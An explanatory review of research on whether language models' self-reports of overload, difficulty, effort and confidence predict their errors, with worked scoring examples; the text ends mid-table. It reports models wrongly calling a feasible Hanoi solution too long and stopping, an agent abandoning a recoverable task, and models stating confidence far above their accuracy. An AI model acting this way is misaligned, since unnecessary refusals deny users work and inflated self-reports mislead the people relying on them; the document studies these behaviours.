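# Language models' reports of overload, difficulty and ambiguity, and whether they track errors

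## What it means for a model to report overload

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, sometimes write that a task is too long, too hard or too confusing, and when asked, they will rate difficulty or effort with a number. A self-report is any statement in which a model describes its own state, effort, difficulty or chance of success. Researchers want to know whether self-reports track real errors and where the reports come from. A self-report may be a decent warning sign of errors even if it doesn't reflect what happens inside the model.

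If a chatbot searches two hundred pages of email for the supplier that missed a deadline, and remarks that the thread is hard to follow, the user needs to know whether to trust its answer less. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Lost in Context*, using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127 moves and twelve need 4,095. The researchers asked six models, all from 2025, to write out every move. Accuracy fell steeply as disks were added. Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 92% of the six-disk puzzles, 41% of the eight-disk puzzles and 8% of the ten-disk puzzles. On the larger puzzles, the models often wrote that the full list would be too long to print, and some stopped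 there. After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when such a statement appeared.

On this puzzle, then, models that report overload do make more errors. Part of the gap arises because a model that declines to write the list of moves cannot get it right. The rest is harder to interpret. Igbinedion and colleagues call the behavior "context anxiety" and treat it as misplaced doubt about puzzles the models could have solved. But by their own figures, the twelve-disk solution really was too long for the Claude models in the experiment. Each move takes these models about 25 tokens (the word-pieces in which models read and write), so the full solution needs roughly 102,000 tokens, and they could output at most 64,000. The ten-disk solution needs about 26,000 tokens and would have fitted, so calling it too long was a bad estimate. The report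 went with failure in both cases.

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and appends it. This computation passes through many layers, and the numbers those layers compute along the way are the model's activations. Most recent models also write out reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning becomes part of the text that later steps build on. Written reasoning tends to raise accuracy on multi-step problems, but it can also be fluent and only loosely connected to the final answer, as Igbinedion and colleagues note from earlier work.

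A model generates a self-report the same way it generates any other text. Developers don't build in a separate mechanism for measuring overload. The information behind the report comes from either the text, which anyone can read, or the model's activations, which users don't see.

### Load, and overload without fatigue

Load is the demand that a task and its presentation place on the system doing it, not a feeling. Cognitive load theory, a framework from educational psychology, divides load into intrinsic and extraneous, and Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) apply this division to models in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the problem, so a long multi-step calculation has more of it than the sum of two numbers. Extraneous load comes from how the problem is presented, for instance when irrelevant text surrounds a simple question or its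 sentences are out of order.

Gupta and colleagues kept the problems the same and changed only how they were presented. When they mixed the sentences of a math word problem with those of other problems in the same prompt, the average accuracy of five open models fell from 89.5% to 55.1%, even though the prompt still contained every fact needed for the answer. But asking the models to remember a three-word sequence while they solved the problems barely changed accuracy (88.3% without the extra task, 88.5% with it). A demand that sounds burdensome to a person may not burden a model, so its effect has to be tested.

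For a system that does not tire, then, overload means errors that rise with demand. A model's weights, the numbers that training fixes, stay the same while it answers, but the input gets longer and messier. An output limit, like the 64,000 tokens in the Hanoi experiment, is different because it stops the model regardless of skill. Neither overload nor an output limit involves a feeling, and an experimenter can measure both without asking the model anything, then check the model's self-reports against those measurements.

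### Four kinds of report

Numeric ratings are the easiest to collect. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate, from 1 to 10, qualities such as effort, their ability and their confidence. The researchers deliberately left most of these terms undefined, and they take no position on whether the ratings reflect real self-monitoring. Such ratings can rank tasks, but it is much less clear what would make an effort score of 7 false.

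A model's forecast of success can be checked against its results. If a model gives itself an 80% chance of being right on each of many questions, it should be right on about 80% of them. Researchers call this agreement calibration. The model can make its forecast before attempting a question, using only the question itself, or afterwards, when it can also use its attempt.

A model may also write, unprompted, that it is confused or giving up, either in the middle of its reasoning or in a message to the user. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) looked at agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) that had abandoned cybersecurity tasks, and found that different models used different language when they quit. One model's failed runs were full of words like "exhausted" and "officially give up". Another model, in the few cases where it quit,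 used procedural words such as "session" and "restart". Unprompted statements are also awkward as evidence because a model that never complains has not reported that all is well.

Finally, a model may write that a request is ambiguous. Taken literally, this describes the request, not the model, and it can be correct even when the model would have guessed the intended meaning. It can also be wrong about where the problem lies. *Drift-Bench* (2026) describes an agent whose first search returned nothing. Without an option to ask the user for clarification, the agent moved on to the next step and finished the task. With that option, it gave up at the same point without asking any questions. The paper interprets this as the agent treating a recoverable tool error as a problem with the request. This is one case, but it suggests that the available options can change whether a model treats a request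 as unclear.

### Four explanations of the same sentence

Imagine that a model writes, halfway through a long problem, that it is losing track of the variables. What produced the sentence?

One possibility is that reports of overload come from monitoring, meaning that the model's activations carry information about how its processing is going and this information shapes what it writes. Everything a model writes passes through its activations, so a report counts as monitoring only if the activations caused it by carrying information about the model's own processing. If reports come from monitoring, the model should report more trouble when its processing goes worse, even if the task looks the same from outside. Its reports should also distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same question. In the strongest version, called privileged access, the reports should contain information that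 an outsider could not work out from the same text.

Some evidence supports the middle prediction. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) held question difficulty constant and found that stated confidence still distinguished right attempts from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a lower confidence rating than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing. A report that tracked only question difficulty could not make this distinction. But a written attempt may contain visible mistakes that a careful reader could also spot without access to the model's internals.

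A more deflationary account is that models infer their reports from surface cues, which are visible features of the task, such as its length or topic, from which anyone could guess how hard it is. If so, reports should rise when a task merely looks harder and stay the same when it contains a hidden trap. A different model reading the same prompt should also give much the same rating. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam and asked them to rate each task's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The models could pick out the very hardest tasks, but below that their ratings barely tracked their own success. A red herring in the question hurt their performance most on problems they had rated easy. These results are roughly what we would expect if the ratings came from surface cues, although the models had little else to go on because they were told not to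 solve the tasks.

An echo is a self-report whose content comes from wording in the prompt. If a report is an echo, changing the wording but not the task should change the report. For example, a model told that the next problem is overwhelming may write that it feels overwhelmed, whatever the problem is. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) tested different messages on models that were stuck. After a first-person message that gave permission to stop, models abandoned the task 36% of the time, against roughly 8 to 14% in every other condition, and what they wrote before quitting took on the message's accepting tone. An impersonal version with equivalent content produced a rate of only 14%, but according to the paper, the first-person version also gave permission more directly, which may account for some of the difference. Quitting after being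 given permission is arguably just compliance, so only the accepting tone looks like an echo.

The remaining explanation is that models imitate how people talk about hard work. They learn from human writing, which includes many complaints from students and programmers, and later training adjusts their tone. If this explanation is right, models should complain where a person would, in words that fit a person better than a program, such as "exhausted". Models with different training should also differ in how much they complain, even when they are equally stuck. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) gave models puzzles with no solution and kept rejecting their answers. Only Google's Gemma and Gemini families produced strongly negative emotional language. If expressed distress directly reflected difficulty, the other models should have shown it too. Those models may register the difficulty equally well but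 have been trained to write about it less emotionally. The comparison is therefore evidence against taking the emotional tone literally, but weaker evidence about whether models monitor difficulty internally.

These explanations can all be partly true of the same report. A report's origin also doesn't determine how useful it is. If long tasks fail more often, a rating that only tracks length will predict failure quite well. But a report based on real monitoring could be nearly useless to a user if the internal signal is weak or the model puts it into words badly.

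### How people rate their own load

The obvious comparison is with people, whose workload researchers usually measure with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s for people operating machines. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The original method takes a weighted average of the six, though many researchers now add them up.

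The concept of mental workload is popular but not very well founded. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, found no agreed definition of it and cite a review that counted 68. They also describe a dispute over whether workload is a real quantity that both questionnaires and bodily measures capture, or only a name for whatever a given questionnaire yields. Different measures of workload often disagree, which favors the second view. An effort score from a language model has the same problem, along with a few that are specific to language models.

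Human ratings of load loosely follow task difficulty. In *GazeMind* (2026), 152 people said aloud how much load they felt every 15 to 30 seconds while they worked through tasks at three set levels of difficulty. The rank correlation between their reports and the set difficulty was 0.45. On easy trials 71% of reports were "low", but on hard trials only 45.3% were "high". Expecting a model's ratings to match difficulty closely would therefore hold it to a higher standard than people meet.

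Psychologists have had people solve trick word problems, geometric puzzles and mental rotation tasks, and rate each item for effort, difficulty or confidence in the answer. Effort and difficulty ratings followed response time more closely than confidence ratings did, and people seem to infer how hard they worked partly from how long it took. Effort ratings predicted correct answers less well than confidence ratings, while difficulty ratings did about as well as confidence. In other experiments, people reported less effort after false positive feedback than after false negative feedback, regardless of how they had performed.

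People also base such ratings on cues, so a model is not different from people just because it does. But the kind of cue matters. A person's response time is information about their own processing that someone who saw only the problem would not have, whereas anyone who sees the prompt can tell how long it is.

People who rate a task as more demanding do not always do worse work. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) found that people who remembered more of a complex task reported slightly higher mental demand (r = 0.13). Presumably some of them were trying harder. A high effort rating can come from someone who is failing or from someone who is coping by working hard, so it is an unreliable warning of error unless experiments show otherwise.

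Models can also fill in the human questionnaire convincingly. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic TLX*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro predict NASA-TLX scores for three computer tasks and compared them with the scores of 162 people who did the tasks. The correlation with the human averages was highest, at 0.834, when the model took on a human persona and carried out the task first. Some of that agreement may come from easily predicted patterns across the six scales, such as the low physical demand of writing to a chatbot. When the model only read the task materials, it still rated the harder versions as more demanding, and in 9 of 12 comparisons the increase was larger than when it had carried out the task. Since a model can produce a believable workload score without doing the task, monitoring is the better explanation of a model's rating of its own workload only if that rating contains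 something that this sort of forecast lacks.

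## Raising load under control and scoring reports against errors

If a model rates one math problem as harder than another and then gets the harder one wrong, the rating may not reflect self-knowledge. The two problems probably also differ in length, topic and wording, and any of these could explain both the rating and the error. A cleaner test is to raise the load of a single problem by a known amount and have the model solve and rate both versions. The correct answer is the same in each, so a reliable fall in accuracy must come from the change. If the ratings track errors, the model should rate the problem as harder when the change lowers accuracy, but not when the change only makes the problem look more demanding.

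A rating that rises with every added paragraph would pass any test in which added paragraphs always increase errors. Researchers therefore need some changes that increase errors and some that don't, and they can only tell which is which by counting errors.

### One problem, presented in different ways

CogLoadBench, Gupta and colleagues' benchmark, has three families of matched problems of this kind. In contextual reasoning, the model follows a chain of five statements about invented substances (Wesalu becomes Wigaha, Wigaha becomes Huna, and so on) and works out where the chain began. In math, it keeps count of someone's tarts through a few gains and losses. In analogy, it works out how a short code changes between two related words, for instance by gaining an exclamation mark at the front, and applies the same change to a new code.

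Each prompt contains one target problem, usually among several others of the same kind, and ends by repeating the question the model must answer. The researchers varied five factors, one at a time: how many other problems surround the target, how closely those problems resemble it, whether there is a side task, the order of the lines, and whether the model must infer one element of the target from context. They used 200 base problems for each factor in each family and ran them on five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the five models' average accuracy in percent, at low and then high load.

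| Change | Math | Contextual reasoning | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 problem in the prompt to 50 (20 for analogy) | 89.3 → 75.3 | 93.3 → 78.6 | 75.5 → 38.3 |
| Surrounding problems resemble the target | 87.8 → 79.7 | 93.8 → 97.8 | 52.3 → 21.0 |
| Side task: remember three words | 88.3 → 88.5 | 97.2 → 95.9 | 45.0 → 38.5 |
| Side task: count a word | 88.3 → 82.2 | 97.2 → 94.8 | 45.0 → 40.8 |
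| Side task: multiply two numbers | 88.3 → 85.1 | 97.2 → 94.3 | 45.0 → 38.6 |
| Lines shuffled across problems | 89.5 → 55.1 | 97.9 → 83.7 | 49.7 → 18.5 |
| One element left to infer | 88.9 → 81.0 | 91.3 → 54.4 | 48.6 → 37.3 |

Shuffling lowered scores sharply, even though each line kept a label showing which problem it belonged to and its place in the order, so a model could have sorted the lines back. Small changes in wording could lower scores just as much. Contextual reasoning fell by 36.9 points when "the latter" replaced a single name, although the prompt still determined the answer and so was not truly ambiguous. The math version replaces a name with "the first person mentioned", which a model could take to mean the first person in the whole prompt, so part of that smaller drop may come from real ambiguity.

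The effects also depended on the task. Surrounding the target problem with similar ones cut analogy accuracy by more than half, because each extra problem demonstrated a competing rule. In contextual reasoning, the same change raised accuracy by four points. Gupta and colleagues point out that the names in the question already identify the right chain, which explains why the similar problems didn't lower accuracy but not why they raised it.

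Adding the memory task barely changed average accuracy in math because one model's large gain offset the other four models' losses. Llama 3.1 8B gained 14.5 points, going from 58.5% to 73.0%, while the others lost between 1 and 6 points, some of which is within the noise. If Llama had rated the version with the memory task as easier, its rating would have been correct, but a comparison with the average would have counted it as an error. Each model's ratings should therefore be compared with its own accuracy.

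Some of these changes test self-reports better than others. Gupta and colleagues compute a load score from models' activations and, as a baseline, checked how well prompt length alone separates high-load prompts from low-load ones. Length separates them perfectly when the load comes from extra problems, but no better than guessing when it comes from shuffling, because a shuffled prompt contains the same lines. If a model's ratings get worse as problems are added, it may only be responding to length. Length can't explain worse ratings after shuffling, although the disorder is still visible in the prompt.

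The benchmark was run on only five small models, and its problems are artificial. The researchers also ran a more realistic test on two larger models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each model a passage from a legal contract and asked it to extract the words that answered a question, then scored the overlap with the correct words from 0 to 100. When they added 49 irrelevant passages, GPT-5's score fell from 68.5 to 40.8 and Sonnet's from 78.0 to 53.6, so extraneous load can hurt larger models too.

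### Longer puzzles and different kinds of error

CogLoadBench mostly doesn't vary intrinsic load. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) varies it along with length and distraction. Each puzzle introduces a few people and lists facts about them, such as the color of their socks and the music they last listened to. A series of updates then changes these facts for everyone who meets some condition, and at the end the model has to give one fact about one person. A difficulty setting from 1 to 10 controls the number of people and kinds of fact and how complicated an update can be. A second setting controls the number of updates, from 20 to 250. A third controls the share of updates that affect the person asked about, from 5% to 95%, and the rest are distractors written in the same form.

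Puzzle length reduced the 22 models' accuracy the most. OpenAI's gpt-5 solved every puzzle with 20 updates, 98% of those with 50 and 76% of those with 250. OpenAI's o3 solved 99%, 98% and 68%, and no other model solved more than 50% of the longest puzzles. Difficulty had less effect on gpt-5 and o3. Accuracy fell from 100% to 82% for gpt-5 and from 96% to 80% for o3 between the lowest difficulty setting and the highest. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably need longer puzzles to show a similar decline.

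Part of the decline comes from a token limit, though, rather than a loss of skill. Kaiser and colleagues capped the prompt and output together at 32,000 tokens. On the 350 longest puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of room 268 times, compared with 32 times for gpt-5. Most of Gemini's failures on these puzzles therefore come from an output limit like the one in the Tower of Hanoi experiment. If Gemini had reported that the puzzle was too long, the report would usually have been correct about the available space, but not about its reasoning.

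Most models were least accurate when 25 to 50% of the updates were relevant and the rest were distractors, and they did better toward either extreme. For gpt-5, accuracy was 97% when almost everything was a distractor, 89% in the middle and 91% when almost everything was relevant. A likely reason is that the total number of updates stays fixed, so adding distractors raises extraneous load but reduces the intrinsic work by leaving fewer updates that matter. A model that rated a puzzle full of distractors as easy could therefore well be right, but an experimenter who scored ratings against the number of distractors, instead of against errors, would count that rating as wrong.

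Accuracy also counts very different errors as the same. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, separates them with a word-replacement task. The model must copy a text of random words while applying a list of rules that each replace one word with another. A program aligns the output with the correct version and sorts the errors. The model may have lost its place and skipped or repeated a stretch of text, kept its place but made the wrong replacement, or changed a word that no rule covers, which Kutomanov calls a misfire.

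Kutomanov's earlier version of the experiment checked only whether the right replacement stood in the right position, and ignored misfires. When he went back and sorted the answers from GPT-4o mini, at most 16% of the failures he had originally counted were wrong replacements by a model that had kept its place. The rest came from the model losing its place or from the old scoring method failing to match the lines. When the model had kept its place, it broke a rule only about 5% of the time.

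Kutomanov measured seven models in this way. The estimated number of rules at which a model gets half of its replacements wrong ranged from 10 to about 36. All seven lost their place more often as the share of words to replace went up. But some kinds of load improved performance. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite kept its place better in longer texts, and its odds of making a wrong replacement were about one-sixth as high when every word needed replacing as when very few did. Kutomanov leaves the cause open, but replacing every word may be a more regular task than switching between copying and replacing.

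This kind of sorting could make self-reports much easier to check. "I have lost my place" and "these rules are confusing" are different claims, and ordinary accuracy scores don't show which is true, but a program can determine this on Kutomanov's task.

### Errors and reports on the same prompts

These three studies measured errors and didn't ask the models for ratings, but some self-reports appeared anyway. In CogniLoad, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave 605 unclassifiable answers on the 3,500 longest puzzles, and in many of them it claimed that the puzzle had no solution. Kaiser and colleagues correctly count these answers as failures but don't examine them as reports.

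The Tower of Hanoi experiment recorded both errors and self-reports as it raised intrinsic load, but the self-reports were unprompted remarks rather than ratings.

For extraneous load, *Reasoning Shift* (2026) comes closer to such a test. In its experiment, a model rates its confidence in a partial solution, made by removing the last 64 tokens from the model's written reasoning on a problem. On average, the model was more confident in the same reasoning when additional context was present than in the clean baseline. The extra context apparently raised the model's confidence, whereas a useful warning about load would lower it.

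*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that the entropy of the models' output rose steadily as the number of misleading passages per question increased from zero to ten. Entropy is computed from the model's token probabilities and is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. It is not a self-report, because the model does not state it. The uncertainty in a model's token probabilities may therefore rise under load while its stated confidence fails to fall. However, the results for entropy and stated confidence come from different experiments, and confirming this would require a study that measures both in the same model on the same prompts.

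The tasks in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) would suit such a study. A program generates each task along with its single correct long answer, so researchers can score errors and uncertainty piece by piece as the output grows. Amit and colleagues also planted errors partway through answers and found that later mistakes come partly from earlier errors and partly from the answer's growing length. A model could therefore have good reason to report trouble late in an answer that started well.

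No study seems to have combined CogLoadBench's matched prompts with a self-report question after each one yet. Such a study would take few resources and would show directly whether a model's ratings get worse when its own accuracy falls and stay the same when it doesn't.

### Scoring a set of ratings

A study that has both errors and ratings needs a way to compare them. In an invented example, a model rates eight questions for difficulty from 1 to 10 and answers them. It gets three wrong, which it rated 8, 7 and 5, and five right, which it rated 6, 4, 3, 3 and 2.

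The AUROC is the share of failure-success pairs in which the failure has the worse rating, with each tie counting as half a pair. Pairing every failure with every success gives 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. The failure has the higher difficulty rating in 14 of them, and the exception is the failure rated 5 paired with the success rated 6. The AUROC is therefore 14/15, or about 0.93.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it suits effort or difficulty scores, which have no natural unit. For the same reason, a model can have an excellent AUROC and still be very overconfident. To check for overconfidence, a researcher has to convert the ratings into chances of success. One simple rule converts a difficulty rating r into a forecast of 1 − r/10, so a rating of 8 becomes a 20% chance of success. The three failures then have forecasts of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the five successes have 0.4, 0.6,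 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8.

The calibration gap is the average forecast minus the actual success rate. The average forecast is 0.525 and the model got 5 of 8 right, or 0.625, so the gap is −0.10 and the model is underconfident. Adding 0.2 to every forecast doesn't change their order, so the AUROC is still 14/15. But the average forecast rises to 0.725 and the gap to +0.10, so the model is now overconfident.

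Real gaps can be much larger. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes models that got only 16 to 29% of questions right on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

An average can also look fine by accident, if a model is too confident on some questions and not confident enough on others. The Brier score avoids this by scoring each forecast separately. It squares the difference between each forecast and its result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) and averages the squares over all the questions, so lower is better. In the invented example it comes to 0.14. Forecasting the overall success rate of 0.625 every time would score 0.234, so the ratings clearly improve the forecasts.

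A single Brier score mixes two things that researchers usually want to know separately: whether the forecasts have the right size, and whether they distinguish good answers from bad ones. A standard way of splitting it, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues use for their ratings, begins by sorting the answers into groups with similar forecasts. Then:

Brier score ≈ calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

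Calibration error is the squared difference between a group's average forecast and its success rate, averaged over the groups with each weighted by its size. Resolution is the squared difference between a group's success rate and the overall success rate, averaged the same way. Base uncertainty is the overall success rate times the overall failure rate, so it depends on how hard the questions were for the model, not on the forecasts.

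In the example, the four lowest forecasts form one group and the four highest form another. The low group has an average forecast of 0.35, and one of its four answers is right. The high group averages 0.70, and all four of its answers are right.

- Calibration error: the average of (0.35 − 0.25)² and (0.70 − 1)², which is 0.05.
- Resolution: the average of (0.25 − 0.625)² and (1 − 0.625)², which is about 0.141.
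- Base uncertainty: 0.625 × 0.375, which is about 0.234.

These combine to about 0.144. The small difference from 0.14 arises because the forecasts within each group are not identical.

A model that gave a forecast of 0.625 for every question would have no calibration error, but its resolution would be zero and its AUROC 0.5, so its forecasts would be useless as a warning. Adding 0.2 to every forecast in this example leaves the Brier score at 0.14 and the calibration error at 0.05, because the forecasts are now too high by as much as they were too low before. Only the signed gap shows the switch from underconfidence to overconfidence. The expected calibration error, another common measure, also misses this change because it averages the size of the gap across groups and ignores its direction.

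Calibration results depend on how researchers choose to convert ratings into forecasts. Bhattacharyya and colleagues rescale ratings such as effort and treat them as chances of success. That is reasonable, but a model that reports an effort of 7 hasn't reported a 30% chance of success. A finding that effort is better calibrated than confidence therefore partly reflects the rescaling, whereas an AUROC does not.

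Missing ratings can also distort the score. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, asked a small agent to state, at each step of a task, the chance that it would eventually succeed. When the agent gave no readable number, the scoring used 50%. On one set of shopping tasks, the untrained agent gave a readable number only 8% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.502. This near-chance result may mainly reflect the agent's failure to follow the format, rather than an inability to predict success, because identical ratings count as ties and push the AUROC toward 0.5.

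### What a rating adds

A rating can have a high AUROC and still add no new information about errors. If it only tracks length, for example, a word count would predict errors just as well. Comparing a baseline predictor with and without the rating tests whether the rating adds anything.

Hathidara trained the agent to forecast its own success in three text-based environments, two in which it carries out tasks in a simulated world and one in which it shops online. Training raised the AUROC of its forecasts from near chance to 0.681, 0.722 and 0.850. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output, not its stated confidence, reached 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799. It beat the trained agent in the first two environments, presumably because attempts that run long are more likely to be failing.

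Hathidara then statistically removed the part of the stated confidence that step number and output length could explain. The remainder still had an AUROC of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811 in the three environments, while the untrained agent's forecasts scored close to 0.5 after the same procedure. Training had therefore added some information beyond step number and length, but in the first two environments it added less than the raw scores suggest.

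Bhattacharyya and colleagues express added value with McFadden's pseudo-R². They fit a formula that predicts success from the ratings and compute its log-likelihood, which measures how probable the formula makes the results that actually occurred. They then compare it with a formula that knows only the overall success rate:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the ratings ÷ log-likelihood without them)

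A value of 0 means the ratings don't help, and 1 would be perfect prediction. To find out what effort adds to confidence, the researchers compute the value with confidence alone, then with both, and take the difference. On the data used for fitting, an extra predictor can't lower the value and almost always raises it slightly, so a tiny gain means little unless it also appears on new questions.

How well a rating predicts errors alone can differ greatly from how much it adds to another predictor. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) compares stated confidence with a predictor computed from the models' written reasoning. For Gemini on medical questions, stated confidence alone had a respectable AUROC of 0.751, but adding it to the other predictor improved the result by only 0.002. For Claude on MMLU-Pro, adding it improved the result by 0.112. The meaning of a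 gain also depends on the baseline. If adding effort ratings to confidence ratings improves prediction, the effort ratings contain information that the confidence ratings lack, but both might still be based on how the task looks.

### When pooled ratings mislead

Ratings most commonly look better than they are because easy and hard topics have been pooled. In another invented example, a model answers 100 questions on an easy topic and 100 on a hard one, and gets 90 of the easy questions and 30 of the hard ones right. It rates every easy question 2 for difficulty and every hard question 8. Within either topic the ratings are all the same, so they can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. When all 200 questions are pooled, the AUROC rises to 0.81, because most failures come from the hard topic and most successes from the easy one.

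The arithmetic behind this is simple. Some of the failure–success pairs come from the same topic and the rest from different topics. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) writes the pooled score as a weighted average of the two:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within + (1 − λ) × AUROC between

where λ is the share of pairs from the same topic. In the invented example λ is 0.31, the AUROC within topics is 0.5 and the AUROC between topics is 0.95.

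The same formula works for individual questions if the model attempts each one several times. This test is stricter, because a predictor that uses only the question must give every attempt the same score, so its AUROC within a question is exactly 0.5. But most studies have just one attempt per question. λ is then zero, and even a high pooled AUROC can't show by itself that the ratings contain information about the attempt, because question difficulty alone could have produced it.

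Even with repeated attempts at each question, pairs from different questions far outnumber pairs from the same question. They made up 99% of pairs on average in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), which tested certainty measures based on models' token probabilities rather than self-reports. One measure scored 0.801 on pairs from different questions and 0.583 on pairs from the same question. The weaker result barely affected the pooled score, which was 0.799.

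Pooling can even reverse a comparison. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) points out that one method can beat another overall but lose to it on the separate parts of the data, a problem closely related to Simpson's paradox. Pooling can also hide subjects where a model's confidence is uninformative. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) broke down the stated confidence of 33 models by subject on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. One model had an overall AUROC of 0.712, but its AUROC was 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science, where its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

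A pooled score is still appropriate for deciding which requests to send to a person, since it helps to know which topics are hard. Bhattacharyya and colleagues deliberately measure how well ratings predict failure when nothing is known about the task, because a general chatbot receives a mixture of easy and hard requests. But they also find that models give more optimistic ratings on tasks with higher average accuracy, so some of the pooled result may come from telling easy tasks from hard ones rather than from judging individual answers.

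Hathidara compares agents' ratings between tasks, and then between successful and failed attempts at the same task, where possible at the same step. After training, the agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much less able to tell which of its attempts at the same task would succeed.

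## How well ratings of effort, difficulty and likely success predict errors

Most research on how models rate their own answers has collected only confidence ratings. Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected confidence and six other ratings on the same answers, and found that models' ratings of the effort they spent and their ability at the task usually predict errors better than confidence does. Difficulty ratings did much worse on the economics exam in *Wrong and More Confident*, where they had no useful relation to accuracy across the half of the problems that the models rated easiest.

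### Ratings given after answering

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested twelve models, ranging from open ones with 3 or 4 billion parameters to GPT 5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their 38 tasks cover eight domains, including coding, math, science and understanding people. Each domain has a standard set of about 400 questions and a hard set of similar size, drawn from benchmarks that models still did poorly on.

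After each answer, the model gave seven ratings. Effort, understanding and ability concern how well it can cope with the task, while pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to its goals are closer to feelings. The model always rated confidence last so that this rating couldn't influence the others. The earlier ratings could still have influenced confidence, but the ratings stayed much the same when the researchers asked for one at a time.

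For each model, the researchers compared the AUROC of its best rating with that of confidence. On the standard questions, the best rating's AUROC was higher by an average of 0.101 for the three proprietary models and 0.084 for the nine open ones. On the hard questions, the differences were 0.067 and 0.089, respectively. The best rating was usually effort or ability. One of the feeling-like ratings was best for only one model, a small Qwen.

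Effort ratings also improve predictions that already use confidence. Adding them raised the pseudo-R² by up to 0.11 on standard questions and 0.14 on hard ones, with the largest gains among the open models. For the proprietary models, no single rating added as much as 0.05 on the standard questions, but the ability rating added 0.115 for Claude on the hard ones. Pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance each added almost nothing. Adding all the extra ratings together raised the pseudo-R² by as much as 0.17.

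A plain average of the seven ratings predicts errors worse than confidence alone, by 0.07 to 0.12 in AUROC, because the uninformative ratings count as much as the informative ones. A program that learned from graded answers how to weigh the ratings beat confidence alone. On standard questions, its best version gained 0.053 for proprietary models and 0.107 for open ones. On hard questions, it gained 0.107 for proprietary models and 0.169 for open ones. A developer with graded answers for a particular kind of task could use this method, but a user asking a one-off question could not.

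Confidence predicts errors better when the model has to do extra work to produce it, such as listing its four best guesses with a confidence for each. In a test with four models, this method raised the AUROC of GPT's confidence to 0.89, the same as that of its plain ability rating. For the two open models, effort ratings had AUROCs of 0.89 (Qwen) and 0.83 (Llama), still well above those of confidence obtained by reasoning or working in steps.

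Confidence ratings probably predict errors poorly partly because models give almost every answer a high score, which leaves many ties. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model was tested in situations where it should have been uncertain. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, but in 80% when it had to pick a number, usually the top of the scale. Models may be less likely to give every answer the same effort score, because neither high nor low effort is obviously better.

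Bhattacharyya and colleagues also had three other language models sort the tasks by the kind of thinking they require. Effort was most often the best predictor on tasks that need reasoning. On tasks that mainly need recall of facts, confidence and ability were more often the best predictors, and effort didn't come second. That makes sense, because recalling a fact wrongly takes no more work than recalling it correctly. Errors were also generally easier to predict on recall tasks than on reasoning tasks, even when the researchers used the best rating for each kind of task.

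### Choosing a rating in advance

These AUROC gains measure how much the best of seven ratings improves on confidence. The researchers picked the best rating for each model after seeing the results. Confidence is one of the seven, so the gain cannot be negative, even if all the ratings are equally good and differ only by luck.

Chance can explain only a little of the highest-scoring rating's advantage over confidence. Each model answered about 3,200 questions in each set, so chance would typically move an AUROC by about 0.01. If seven equally good ratings varied independently by that much, the highest would be about 0.014 above confidence on average. The actual gains were five to seven times as large.

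The more serious practical problem is that a user has to choose a rating before knowing which one works best for the model, and effort worked best for some models while ability worked best for others. Asking every model about effort would therefore give a smaller average gain than the published one. The pseudo-R² results are more useful here because they are for named ratings, but figures such as 0.14 are the highest across the models and not typical.

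An experiment on abstaining is closer to a user's situation, because it fixes the rating beforehand. Six models took the hard questions and could decline to answer. In some conditions they first had to reflect on their confidence, effort, ability or all three. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on the questions it answered, with an F1 score in parentheses. F1 runs from 0 to 1. It is high only if the model skipped most of the questions it would have got wrong, and would have got most of the skipped questions wrong.

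| Model | Must answer | May abstain | Reflects on confidence | Reflects on effort | Reflects on ability | Reflects on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 38.5 | 44.8 (0.387) | 45.6 (0.419) | 45.7 (0.425) | 43.5 (0.416) | 45.8 (0.426) |
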